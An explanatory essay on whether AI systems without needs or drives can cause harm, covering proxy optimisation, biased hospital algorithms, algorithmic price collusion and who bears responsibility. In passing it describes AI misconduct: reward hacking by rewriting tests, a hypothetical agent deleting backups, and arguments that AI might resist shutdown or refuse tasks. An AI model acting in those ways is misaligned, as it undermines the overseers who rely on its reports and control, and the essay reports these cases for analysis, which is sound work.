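# Can an AI system without needs or drives cause harm, and who is responsible if it does?

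## What does it mean to say that an AI has no needs or drives?

Some AI researchers and philosophers hold that an AI system cannot be dangerous by itself because it has no hunger, fear or ambition. On this view, a machine does harm only when somebody directs it to, and people are to blame. Critics answer that software can steer toward an outcome, and do damage on the way, without feeling or wanting anything. Much of the disagreement arises because people use the word "want" to mean at least four different things.

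Navigation apps are an everyday example of a system without needs or drives. Hall Lane in Newtown, Connecticut, is a country road so narrow that two small cars cannot always pass each other. It carries 125 to 150 vehicles on a typical day, according to the local police chief in Communications of the ACM's *You Can Get There From Here*. Whenever an accident held up the nearby interstate, the apps sent 600 drivers down the lane, some of them in full-sized coaches or lorries towing 50-foot trailers. At least three heavy vehicles bottomed out and needed towing. *Traffic jam by GPS* (Schade, Savino and colleagues, 2024) collected 90 news stories of this kind, 21 of them about heavy goods vehicles on unsuitable roads, and suggested that apps could warn drivers when a route would disrupt a school at dismissal time. The study looked only for problems, so it cannot show how often they occur. *The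 traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* cites a Google simulation of Salt Lake City in which routing cut travel time by 6.5% on average.

Did the apps want to send lorries down Hall Lane? Jane Macfarlane, who studies these side effects at Berkeley, told the magazine that routing algorithms "can't do a whole lot of thinking", and a moment later that they are "very intent on identifying their next route". Both remarks are natural and can be true, because calling an algorithm "intent on" something need not mean that it thinks or wants anything.

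### Four senses of wanting

In the weakest sense, saying that an AI "wants" something means only that the option scores well on a measure. A navigation app compares routes by predicted travel time and returns the fastest, so "it wants the back road" means only that the back road had the shortest predicted time. The city of Berkeley has taken advantage of this by putting giant flowerpots in intersections. Traffic slowed, the apps received the lower speeds as data, and those streets no longer scored well as shortcuts.

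A system can also behave as if it were pursuing a goal. When a driver misses a turn, a navigation app finds another route to the same address, so anyone who knows the destination can predict roughly what the app will do next. A goal in this sense is an outcome that a system steers toward, whether or not it feels anything.

A need is something a system must obtain to keep existing or working, as an animal must obtain food. A phone needs electricity, but its owner plugs it in, and nothing in the routing software would make the phone seek power. A drive is a standing internal push toward certain outcomes, such as an animal's hunger, that nobody has to assign. People who say AI has no needs usually mean that nothing inside it works like hunger. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden argued from this absence that computers cannot care about anything (Boden (2018), in *The Margaret Boden Lecture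 2018*).

The last kind of want is a felt want, a desire that somebody experiences. Thirst, for example, feels unpleasant. A dog waiting at the door may be feeling something as well as positioning itself to get out.

### Training and agents

A navigation app scores routes when someone asks for one. In most current AI, the scoring happens earlier, during training. A neural network is a very long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights, often billions of them. The developer, meaning whoever designs and trains the system, runs an input through the network, scores the output, and uses a program to nudge each weight in the direction that would have improved the score. The developer repeats these steps an enormous number of times. For a language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, the score at first measures how well the model predicts the next piece of a text. Later rounds score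 whole answers or finished tasks, for instance by human ratings or by whether a piece of code passes its tests, and the adjustments make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This training and the app's search through routes are both optimisation, a process that selects whatever scores highest on some measure. The measure is a proxy, a stand-in for what people care about, as travel time stands in for a good journey. None of this requires the network to want a high score, just as a breeder who keeps only the fastest greyhounds will get fast dogs whether or not the dogs care about speed.

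On its own, a language model only turns text into more text. An AI agent is a larger program that uses a model's text to take actions. *The Shadow Self* (2026) describes the usual design as a language model that makes the decisions, connected to other components. The program gives the model a task and a description of the situation. The model writes what to do next, and the program does it (searches the web, runs some code, sends a message), adds the result to the text and calls the model again. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, use the example of research agents, which decide for themselves which sources to trust and how to structure a report, while a human decides the purpose of the research. In their terms, the agent has agency over the means but not the ends. What such a system does depends partly on its developer, on the operator, who puts it to work and sets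 its permissions, and on the user, who gives it the task. An agent with permission to act can carry out a decision without anyone in the position of the lorry drivers on Hall Lane, who could each have declined to turn.

### A thermostat, a chess program, an agent and a dog

| | Scores well on a measure | Behaves as if pursuing a goal | Has needs | Feels wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No, it follows one fixed rule | Borderline | Electricity, which people supply | No |
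| Chess program | Yes, it compares moves by score | Yes | Electricity, which people supply | Almost certainly not |
| Language-model agent | Yes, through training | Yes; whether this amounts to desire is disputed | Electricity and computers, which people supply; whether a goal can produce something like a drive is disputed | Disputed |
| Dog | In part, when it learns from rewards | Yes | Yes, with drives to match | Very probably |

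The thermostat is a borderline case because a mechanical rule and a goal describe it about equally simply. *Agents and Devices* (2018) compares the rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" with the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting". Newton's laws explain a falling stone's path better than a wish to reach the ground does, because the wish leaves the path's parabolic shape unexplained. For AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, a mechanical description of its network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts its play well.

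The stone and the thermostat are examples from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who gave the name "intentional stance" to the strategy of predicting a thing by treating it as a rational agent. It is less clear, even in Dennett's own work, whether using the strategy commits anyone to the view that the thing really has beliefs and desires. In an early passage quoted in *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (2014), Dennett wrote that his definition does not imply that a chess computer really has desires, only that ascribing them explains and predicts its moves. By 1981 he had gone further, writing that anything the strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". The computer scientist John McCarthy had argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that ascribing wants to a machine is sometimes correct if one does it conservatively. *Formalising the intentional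 stance 1* (2024) models what it is to treat a system as if it were trying to make some event as probable as possible, and takes no position on whether the system is truly an agent. Other recent technical work, such as Cano Córdoba's *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), proposes numerical measures of agency and intention.

The disagreement is sharpest over language-model agents. In *AI Wellbeing*, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss Smallville, a simulated town in which a language model ran each character. Every character had a written backstory, a growing log of its observations, and a plan that the model wrote for each day. One character, whose backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, went round the town inviting every resident, asked what activities they would like, and worked the answers into the plan.

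Whether the party planner had desires depends on the theory of desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. The party planner seems to qualify, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that most theories would count it as having desires. A rival theory holds that to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be so. On that theory, a system that feels nothing has no desires, even if it acts toward a goal. A third theory ties desire to learning from rewards, which oddly implies that a creature unable to move or feel could still have desires. The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks that many of his colleagues have confused felt desires with mere goal states (Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*).

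*A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (2026) examines the same Smallville characters and finds no motivational layer in them, since their apparent goals come from the language model's inferences over stored memories and not from any persistent need. This seems to conflict with the previous account, but the two are compatible because a character can have a goal without a drive. The party planner had a goal because somebody had written the party into its backstory, not because anything like hunger pushed it toward one. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) attributes desires to many AI systems, but it defines a desire as a representation of a target state, or a ranking of such states. This is a much weaker claim than saying that these systems feel wants.

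There is less dispute about whether the dog has desires. Philosophers mostly treat animal desires as a fact that a theory of desire has to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that rats seem to want to get away from cats although they presumably have no concept of goodness, which is a problem for the view that desiring something means judging it good.

### Feeling and the capacity to do damage

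In *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, VanRullen (2025) argues that people who expect a machine to become dangerous when it becomes conscious are confusing consciousness with intelligence. A system is conscious if there is something it feels like to be that system. Intelligence, which VanRullen defines in a standard way, is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. If a weak AI gained consciousness but no new abilities, it is hard to see how anyone would be in more danger than before. VanRullen also quotes a thought experiment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that starts with a dangerous system instead. Suppose that you have analysed a program and found that running it will destroy the human race. Learning that the program will also be conscious would not change your prediction.

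The two properties could still be linked in practice, and VanRullen allows for two ways this might happen. Conscious systems might feel empathy for people and so be safer. Alternatively, some advanced abilities might require consciousness, in which case the most capable and most dangerous systems would all be conscious. Both are conjectures. The main argument is also conceptual, with no measurements behind it, but it is convincing within those limits, because what a system can do to the world depends on its abilities, its connections and what it steers toward. VanRullen writes about human extinction, but the reasoning is easier to check on small harms. For example, the lorries got stuck on Hall Lane even though the apps presumably felt nothing.

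### Three claims in one

The popular view that an AI without needs is harmless contains three claims, and a person could accept one of them without the next:

(a) An AI has no motive of its own to harm or dominate anyone.

(b) It therefore does no harm that people did not direct.

(c) People therefore carry all the blame.

Claim (a) is about drives and felt wants, and it does not rule out goals. *Justice After Identity* (2026) says that objectives "are not necessarily interests". Someone can hold that today's systems crave nothing and also that they steer toward outcomes people have set for them, sometimes very effectively.

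Taking away motives removes one source of harm, but claim (b) follows from (a) only if every harm must come from a motive in the machine or an instruction from a person. Hall Lane is a counterexample, because the apps had no motive and no driver or developer asked for coaches on a country lane.

A defender of (b) can reply that people did direct the apps, since developers chose travel time as the measure and drivers asked for a fast route. That is true in a loose sense of "direct". But if choosing the measure counts as directing everything that follows from it, (b) holds for any machine that people have built and set going, including one that does things its makers never foresaw and would have stopped. In that sense, (b) wouldn't reassure anyone worried about safety. If "direct" means that somebody asked for the harmful result or at least accepted it, (b) is a claim about the world that could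 be false. The traffic on one lane proves only that exceptions are possible. Evidence is needed to establish how common they are and how bad they get with more capable systems.

Claim (c) concerns responsibility, which has three meanings. A British government notice, *Is your satnav fit for purpose?*, describes what followed when a lorry hit a bridge in St Helens. The traffic commissioner, who regulates lorry operators, found that the main cause was the driver's failure to do the job professionally, revoked the driver's lorry licence and disqualified the driver for six months. The commissioner also found that the haulage company could have done more to prevent the accident, and permanently curtailed its licence. The notice does not mention a satnav playing any part in this crash, but suppose that one made for cars had shown the route. Causal responsibility means only being one of the causes,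 so the satnav would share it with the driver, the company and the height of the bridge. Moral responsibility means being an appropriate target of blame, and the obvious target here is the driver, perhaps along with a manager who handed out the wrong device. Liability is a legal duty to pay or be punished. It often follows blame, but if the law made hauliers pay for every bridge their lorries damaged, even a company that had taken every precaution would be liable.

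## Why do some hold that an AI that wants nothing is harmless unless people direct it?

People who think an AI without needs is harmless argue mainly for claim (a), that it has no motive of its own. They give different reasons for this claim and disagree about how much follows from it.

### Needs and caring

People often asked Margaret Boden whether robots would take over society. Her answer, which The New York Times' *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025) repeated, was that they "certainly won't want to". The line comes from a 2018 essay, Boden's *Robot says*, which opens with John Marcher, a character in a Henry James novella. Marcher believes that something sets him apart from other people, and it turns out to be that nobody has ever really mattered to him. Boden thought AI systems were like Marcher. Her reasons, in the essay and in the lecture on which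 Boden based it, come to this:

1. People have needs, from food and safety to friendship and respect, and they care about things because of those needs.
2. People accept goals only in relation to their needs.
3. Only living organisms have needs, so a computer has none.
4. Nothing therefore matters to a computer, and it has no real goals.

Boden's example for step 2 is a man queuing for a loaf of rye bread. He might be hungry, or hoping to rise socially by making sandwiches for a grand guest, or planning to test the bread for a poison that has made his neighbours ill. Each explanation depends on something he cares about. Boden found no such concern behind a program's moves. AlphaGo felt no satisfaction when it beat the go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, whereas Garry Kasparov was devastated when he lost to a chess computer in 1997.

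Step 3 is the hardest to defend. In *lack of goals is a symptom of the problem, not the cause* (2018), a blog post that quotes the essay at length, Rhys Taylor asks on what grounds anyone can say that a future machine won't have needs. Boden answered that only systems that exist autonomously have needs, and she equated those systems with living organisms, which nearly settles the question by definition. A computer already needs electricity, as a phone does, and lacks only a drive to get it.

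Boden also accused the computer scientist Steve Omohundro of assuming that machines can care. He had argued that AI systems would develop drives to protect themselves. In *Moral zombies*, the philosopher Carissa Véliz similarly objects that "drive" suggests a felt pull, but calling an algorithm driven is "just a manner of speaking". *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) responds to an argument like Boden's by saying that an AI can have goals and carry them out without caring in the ordinary sense. Boden's description of a computer's goals as "empty of feeling" allows for goals in that weaker sense.

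### Evolution and the urge to dominate

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun start from biology. Their argument, in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), runs as follows:

1. Intelligence is a means of reaching goals and does not supply any. It no more creates a drive to dominate than horns do.
2. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured those that had one. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence also helped individuals to dominate others, so people tend to confuse the two.
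3. AI systems never went through natural selection.
4. They therefore have no instinct to survive or dominate, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

In support of step 1, Zador and LeCun point out that female Asian elephants, which are highly intelligent, live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. They suggest that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. A few species can't establish a general law, but step 1 only requires that intelligence can exist without an urge to dominate, and a single intelligent animal without that urge would show this.

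The move from step 3 to step 4 is less secure, because natural selection may not be the only process that can produce such an urge. Training is also a kind of selection, and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that competition between AI companies already subjects their systems to something like natural selection. The philosopher Maarten Boudry disagrees. In Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* (2026), he compares AI development to domesticating animals, because developers decide which systems "reproduce" and favour friendly, obedient ones.

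The comparison holds only while people do the selecting. Boudry expects that software copying itself in the wild would, after millions of rounds of selection, become as hard to get rid of as a weed, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, similarly worries that a simple robot able to build its own replacements might spread like zebra mussels, without any intelligence. Hossaini accepts that current systems pursue only goals that people assign to them, and wants engineering standards to keep it that way, for instance by barring machines from drawing energy directly from their surroundings.

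### Goals that come from outside

Boudry's main argument concerns the word "goal", which he thinks covers two very different things:

1. An evolved creature has lasting drives that it carries from one situation to the next, and self-preservation is central to them.
2. A program's goal is narrow and depends on its context, and people set it from outside.
3. Only lasting goals that hold in every context would give a system a strong incentive to protect itself.
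4. There is therefore no reason to expect AI systems to resist being switched off, unless people breed them under blind selection.

A chess engine picks the moves most likely to win, but it will not resist if its owner unplugs it one move before checkmate. This example is convincing for chess engines. For more capable systems, Boudry writes that their goals "should always be conditional and time-bounded", so that a system pursues a task only while it is running and subject to further instructions. This is sensible advice to developers, but it cannot show that all systems will be built that way. Boudry adds that language models do nothing until someone prompts them. In an agent, however, the surrounding program sends the prompts after the first request.

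Harvey and Heylighen trace an AI's goals mainly to the people who use it. Harvey (2024), in *Motivations for Artificial Intelligence, for Deep Learning, for ALife*, argues that researchers have overwhelmingly built AI as tools for people, with "no agency or motivations of their own". Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, contrasts a river in a drought, which does nothing to refill itself, with a thirsty animal, which will travel far to find water. Heylighen thinks language models lack the animal's kind of drive, because they produce text for people and get their goals from users' prompts.

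### What a machine that cared would be like

A school of cognitive science called the enactive approach has the most detailed account of what a machine would need in order to care about anything. It grew out of the work of the Chilean neuroscientist Francisco Varela, and the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo explained it to a journalist in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). The argument has six steps:

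1. A living cell makes itself. Its chemical reactions produce the parts that carry out those reactions, including the membrane around them. Varela and the biologist Humberto Maturana called this autopoiesis, or self-production.
2. The cell has to do two things that conflict. It must let in matter and energy to rebuild itself, and it must shut the world out to remain a separate thing.
3. It therefore has to regulate what passes through the membrane, according to its own state and its surroundings. This is the step that Di Paolo, in *Autopoiesis, adaptivity, teleology, agency*, added to Varela's theory in 2005 under the name of adaptivity.
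4. The balance is precarious, meaning that nothing guarantees it. If regulation fails, the cell falls apart, so some things are good for the cell and others are bad.
5. A system cares about what it does when its own existence depends on getting things right in this way.
6. A language model's existence does not depend on what it writes, so it does not care.

A chatbot would resemble a cell only if producing the right words maintained its network and producing the wrong ones made the network decay. But a foolish answer leaves its weights unchanged. A company may withdraw a model that answers badly, but companies also withdraw faulty appliances, which have no needs. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that language models have no standards of success of their own and rely on outside signals to tell good outputs from bad. According to *Naturalizing relevance realization*,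 an organism's most basic standard is that the right thing to do is whatever keeps it alive.

Di Paolo can imagine a machine that meets the conditions. It would be a robot whose skills fade unless it uses them, but which can overheat when it does. It needs those skills to restore its own energy and temperature, so every action matters to it. If somebody gave this robot a task, it might ask to do it later. Its own survival would come first because, by step 4, things are good or bad for it only in relation to its survival. The robot would therefore be less obliging than a chatbot, which works whenever it is asked. Di Paolo used to ask students whether they really wanted an autonomous robot, since it might decline to go to Mars and suggest that they go instead.

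The robot is a thought experiment, so its behaviour is predicted from the theory, not observed. Enactivists also disagree about whether a machine could qualify as autonomous. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) says that stricter versions of enactivism tie autonomy to a living metabolism, while softer ones allow artificial kinds of self-maintenance. On the softer view, which Di Paolo's robot seems to fit, current designs lack needs, but engineers could change that. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told Quanta that a sufficiently intelligent system would work out that it must survive to reach its goals. His argument is about planning and does not require the system to care.

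In Di Paolo's comparison, the robot's reluctance would be a nuisance, but it would sometimes prevent harm. A machine with nothing at stake wouldn't refuse a dangerous job out of fear for itself, so any refusal has to come from its training or from the people around it.

### Takeover, or any harm at all?

Most of these authors rule out only some kinds of harm. In *Thinking intelligently about artificial intelligence*, Boden (2018) told an interviewer that robots don't want anything and do what people design them to do, but added that they might find "solutions which don't suit us" to the problems people give them. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Quanta also interviewed, doubts that an AI with a goal would gather power to achieve it, since a person sent to fetch a coffee doesn't. But she warned that if people give these systems access to things like bank accounts, then "even if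 they're just role-playing, it could still have catastrophic effects".

| | Denies | Grants |
|---|---|---|
| Boden | That robots will want to take over | Solutions that don't suit people |
| Zador and LeCun | That AI will seek dominance of its own accord | Use as a weapon, failures where lives depend on the system, "unknown unknowns" |
| Harvey | That AI tools have motives of their own | Risks to society, for which users are to blame |
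| Boudry | That AI has selfish goals | Behaviour that works like deception, and danger from self-replicating software |
| Heylighen | That language models have a drive to survive or dominate | Loopholes in what designers ask for, and serious side effects |
| Mitchell | That having a goal leads an AI to seek power | Catastrophic effects from systems that only play a role |

Harvey comes closest to denying that an AI can cause harm people did not direct, by placing the blame "exclusively on human users". But a person can be to blame for harm that nobody intended, so blaming users does not rule out harm they did not direct.

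### From "no motive" to "no harm"

The example of the lorries on Hall Lane has already shown that claim (b), that an AI does no harm people did not direct, does not follow from claim (a). The defenders' own concessions support this. If a medical system misreads a scan and a patient dies, for instance, the system had no motive and nobody told it to make the mistake. Heylighen accepts that AI systems can exploit loopholes in the measures their designers chose, because it is hard to put everything people value into one measure. Boudry notes in *What Does AI Want?* that a virus may not want to kill anyone but can still "wreak plenty of havoc".

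Harvey's remark that the robots "could not care less" would not reassure critics who have long said that the lack of caring is itself the danger. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) describes the risk from highly intelligent machines as one of indifference, not malevolence, and compares it to how humans have treated less intelligent species.

Claim (a) still has some value for safety. A system without ambition or resentment will not attack people out of ambition or resentment, and an analogy with human conquerors is not a good enough reason to expect it to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that some mechanisms of dangerous behaviour do not require malevolence, but that showing a particular system will behave dangerously takes evidence about its abilities, opportunities and safeguards. Without that evidence, the lack of a motive does not establish that a system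 is safe or that it is dangerous.

### From "no motive" to "users are to blame"

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to manage its files. An employee asks it to cut the storage bill, and the agent deletes the only backups. The employee is the user and made a reasonable request. The company is the operator and let the agent delete files without approval. The developer trained the agent in a way that rewarded finishing tasks but did little to discourage reckless methods. The agent's lack of motives may mean that it can't be blamed, but that is no reason to blame the employee rather than the company or the developer.

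Harvey's conclusion therefore needs a further argument, unless "users" means everyone who builds or deploys AI. Heylighen's account of where goals come from has a similar gap, because what an agent does depends on its training and permissions as well as its prompt. In the essay, Boden herself named manufacturers and retailers as well as users. When the interviewer raised driverless cars, she added the designers and the programmers, "who may be dead", asked how much responsibility politicians had for the rules, and said that the courts would have to sort it out. Zador and LeCun write that in the worst case "we will have only ourselves to blame", which is too broad to help anyone decide who should answer for the backups.

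The defenders' best reply is that someone gave an AI system every objective it has. Boden held that the goals of some human being can always explain why a computer follows any goals at all. The agent deleted the backups to make a saving that the employee had asked for, using a method that the developer's training had made likely and the company had permitted. Nobody foresaw the result, but all of them could have chosen differently. On this view, an unwelcome surprise is evidence of somebody's carelessness, not of what the machine wants.

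This is a good reason not to let a company blame its software, but it supports claim (b) no better than the same reply did for the navigation apps. "Put there by someone" is also less accurate for a trained network than for a chess program, because developers choose the measure and the training text but not each thing the network learns from them. Boudry concedes that developers may increasingly resemble early animal breeders, who selected for visible traits without knowing about genes. He also says that language models learn from human writing how people lie and manipulate, and that this persists "no matter how hard one tries to stamp it out" in later training. By choosing to train on that writing, developers help cause whatever the model does with it, but a habit they tried to remove is hardly an objective they put there.

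## How can optimisation do harm when nothing is wanted?

Optimisation does harm mainly because its measure leaves things out. Time, money and attention are limited, so a system can often improve its score only by taking them from something it doesn't measure. The apps that sent lorries down Hall Lane scored routes by travel time and did not account for the road's width. A system can cause such harm without anyone wanting it, because it needs only a measure and a way of trying alternatives.

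### A timetable with one subject left out

Suppose a school has twelve lesson hours a week to divide among maths (a), reading (b) and music (c). The first hours of a subject do more good than later ones, so let the true value of a timetable be √a + √b + √c. The school uses a program to set the timetable. Official tests cover only maths and reading, so the program's proxy for that value is √a + √b. The program makes small changes to the timetable and keeps those that raise the proxy.

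At the start, maths and reading have two hours each and music has eight, which is too many. The program's first changes are improvements, and by the time every subject has four hours, the true value has risen from 5.66 to its maximum of 6. But moving hours from music to the other subjects still raises the proxy, so the program continues until music has none. Between (4,4,4) and (6,6,0), the proxy rises from 4 to 4.90, while the true value falls from 6 to 4.90.

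The school's loss is limited, because a school can drop music without disaster. For something people can't live without, such as drinking water, a logarithm describes the value better than a square root does, because it falls without limit as the quantity approaches zero. The table shows the same twelve units under both assumptions.

| Split (a, b, c) | Proxy with roots | True value with roots | Proxy with logarithms | True value with logarithms |
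|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 8 | 2.83 | 5.66 | 1.39 | 3.47 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 5.5, 5.5, 1 | 4.69 | 5.69 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| 5.95, 5.95, 0.1 | 4.88 | 5.19 | 3.57 | 1.26 |
| 5.995, 5.995, 0.01 | 4.90 | 5.00 | 3.58 | −1.02 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 | 3.58 | No lower limit |

With logarithms, cutting c from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the proxy by less than 0.02 and lowers the true value by about 2.3. The program makes the change anyway, because any gain in the proxy is enough. Someone who watched only the proxy would see steady progress while the true value fell.

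### The general result

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that optimising a proxy does harm under fairly general conditions. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world and prefer more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs among them. The proxy rewards only some of these attributes, and the system raises it as far as possible without anyone intervening.

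Choose any level of value, however terrible. The theorem guarantees that the system will eventually bring the world down to that level or below it, whichever attributes the proxy includes, if two conditions hold:

- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than the chosen level. In mathematical terms, the set of feasible states with at least that much value is compact, whatever the level.
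- At least one attribute that the proxy omits can fall low enough. If it hits a floor while life is still tolerable, the damage stops there.

The timetable with square roots fails the condition about the floor, because hours of music can't go below zero and the true value at that point is still 4.90. The version with logarithms has no such floor. When the condition about pushing too far holds, the usual reason is diminishing returns, where each further unit of something is worth less or requires giving up more of everything else.

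Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a feed that recommends articles and videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement quality. In the simulation, total value rises for a while, levels off and then drops. The same happens for every other pair of attributes the designers could have picked. The equations are made up, so the simulation doesn't measure how much harm any real feed does.

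The proof does not depend on how the system optimises, and it assumes nothing about feelings, needs or drives. It therefore applies equally to a table of numbers and to an agent that plans. But it describes what happens after the system has pushed the proxy as far as possible. Real systems usually stop earlier, and stopping at (4,4,4) would have left the school better off than it began. The theorem does not show how soon the damage starts.

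Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two remedies. The first is to require the system to leave the omitted attributes exactly as they are. Every gain in a suitable proxy is then a real gain, but the requirement is hard to specify when there are many such attributes and nobody has written them down. The second is for people to keep revising the measure so that it always covers the attributes that matter most at the time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this works if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. The system must also not interfere with the revisions, and whether having a goal gives it a reason to interfere is a separate question.

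A proxy can go wrong by counting too much as well as too little. Suppose a dispatch program earns 100 points for each delivered parcel, and somebody adds 5 points for every minute a loaded van stands at the depot, because loaded vans usually go on to make deliveries. A round trip takes an hour and earns 100 points, while an hour at the depot earns 300, so the program keeps the vans at the depot and delivers nothing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves a theorem about cases with this structure. In its main example, the mistaken reward for the means is also only a twentieth of the reward for the end, and the best policy under that proxy never pursues the end.

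Economists knew about this problem long before machine learning. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government relies on them for control. The usual wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her wording is too strong as a universal rule, since test scores in the timetable example were a good enough target for the first half of the optimisation. The law also covers several mechanisms. For instance, choosing the highest scorers on any test selects partly for luck, even when nobody games the test.

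### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and easier appointments. Places are limited, so hospitals use software to decide who needs them most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a widely used commercial algorithm, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large teaching hospital.

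The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, and the hospital automatically put forward anyone whose score was in the top 3%. The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients, but Black patients had to be considerably sicker to get the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

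The American health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had less access to care. A program that learned to predict spending therefore ranked Black patients as healthier than equally ill white patients, even though it did not use race as an input. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would have raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

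Unlike in the timetable case, the measure did damage without being pushed to an extreme, because cost was a biased guide to illness from the first day. As with the timetable, optimising the measure used up a limited resource. Here the resource was places on the programme, which went to healthier people while sicker people went without.

The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a national data set of about 3.7 million patients. When they replaced predicted cost with a combination of cost and health, the number of excess chronic conditions among Black patients with the same scores fell by 84%. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule forbidding hospitals and insurers that receive federal money from discriminating through decision software. They must also look for tools that take race as an input, but that search could miss a program like this one, which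 never used race.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

Cost was a poor measure of what hospitals cared about, but a pricing system can harm other people even when it optimises exactly what the company wants.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates a market in which two firms sell similar products that cost 1 each to supply. If each firm sets its most profitable price given the other's price, both end up charging about 1.47. A single owner of both firms would charge about 1.92, and each firm would then earn about 50% more. This high price is difficult to maintain because if one firm cut its price to 1.66 while its rival stayed at 1.92, its profit for that period would rise by about a fifth and the rival's would fall by about two-fifths. Human managers sometimes make illegal agreements to prevent such cuts.

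In the simulation, each of two firms set its price with a program called a Q-learner. The program keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from each possible next price, given the latest prices. It usually chooses the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another at random, and corrects the estimate after each result. The two programs could not communicate, and nobody programmed them to cooperate. After hundreds of thousands of periods of practice, the firms' profits had typically moved 70 to 90% of the way from the competitive level to what a single owner of both firms would earn.

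This could simply have meant that the programs were bad at competing. To check, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price in response, and over the next several periods both returned to roughly the old level. Economists expect cartels to hold together through this pattern of punishment and forgiveness. The programs did this without wanting anything, since each was just a table of profit estimates.

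Q-learners need long and costly training, and competitors can exploit them. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, therefore repeated the experiment with language models, which are already trained. In their main test, GPT-4 set the prices for both firms through separate agents that could not exchange messages. In each period, an agent received the cost, up to 100 periods of past prices, its own sales and profits, and its notes from the previous period. It then wrote new notes and chose a price. Its instructions were to put long-run profit first, and did not mention collusion or that the competitor was also a program.

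The researchers tested two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of 300 periods for each. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level. One repeated that the agent should not do anything to undermine profit. The other included a reminder that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Agents with the repeated emphasis on profit charged substantially more, sometimes even more than a single owner would, and their combined profits came close to the maximum. The reminder added no new information, since agents that hadn't received it consistently answered yes when the researchers asked whether undercutting sells more. A manager could write either version without suspecting that the choice would cost customers money.

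Fish and colleagues also tried to find out why prices stayed high. Of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one, by a measure of similarity. The researchers then rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it continue. The agents set substantially higher prices, which showed that the written plans affect behaviour. Counting phrases could not have shown this. But so few sentences mention price wars that avoiding them can be only part of the explanation, and nobody yet knows what in the training produced that tendency.

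In the August 2026 version of the paper, Fish and colleagues report similar results with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and with unequal demand, random noise, and firms that use different pricing agents. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) studies markets that mix different language models. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes experiments from 2024 in which language models running rival firms divided a market by specialising in certain products, again without direct communication. It also describes work by Affonso (2026) on shopping agents, which are programs that choose products on a customer's behalf. Online platforms and sellers independently learned complementary strategies that exploited the agents' biases, and customers lost out although nobody had made an agreement.

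Almost all of this evidence comes from simulations, but Delta, Virgin Atlantic and the Chinese second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI for pricing, according to Fish and colleagues. They also cite a 2026 study by Adams and colleagues, which found that the markups of firms using AI pricing grew faster than those of other firms. This could be because such programs weaken competition, because they are better at finding out what customers will pay, or because firms with growing markups are more likely to buy them.

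### When training rewards silence

Training can give a system harmful habits before anyone uses it. One is reward hacking, which means earning a high score through a loophole instead of doing the task. For instance, a coding model might rewrite a set of tests so that its program passes them.

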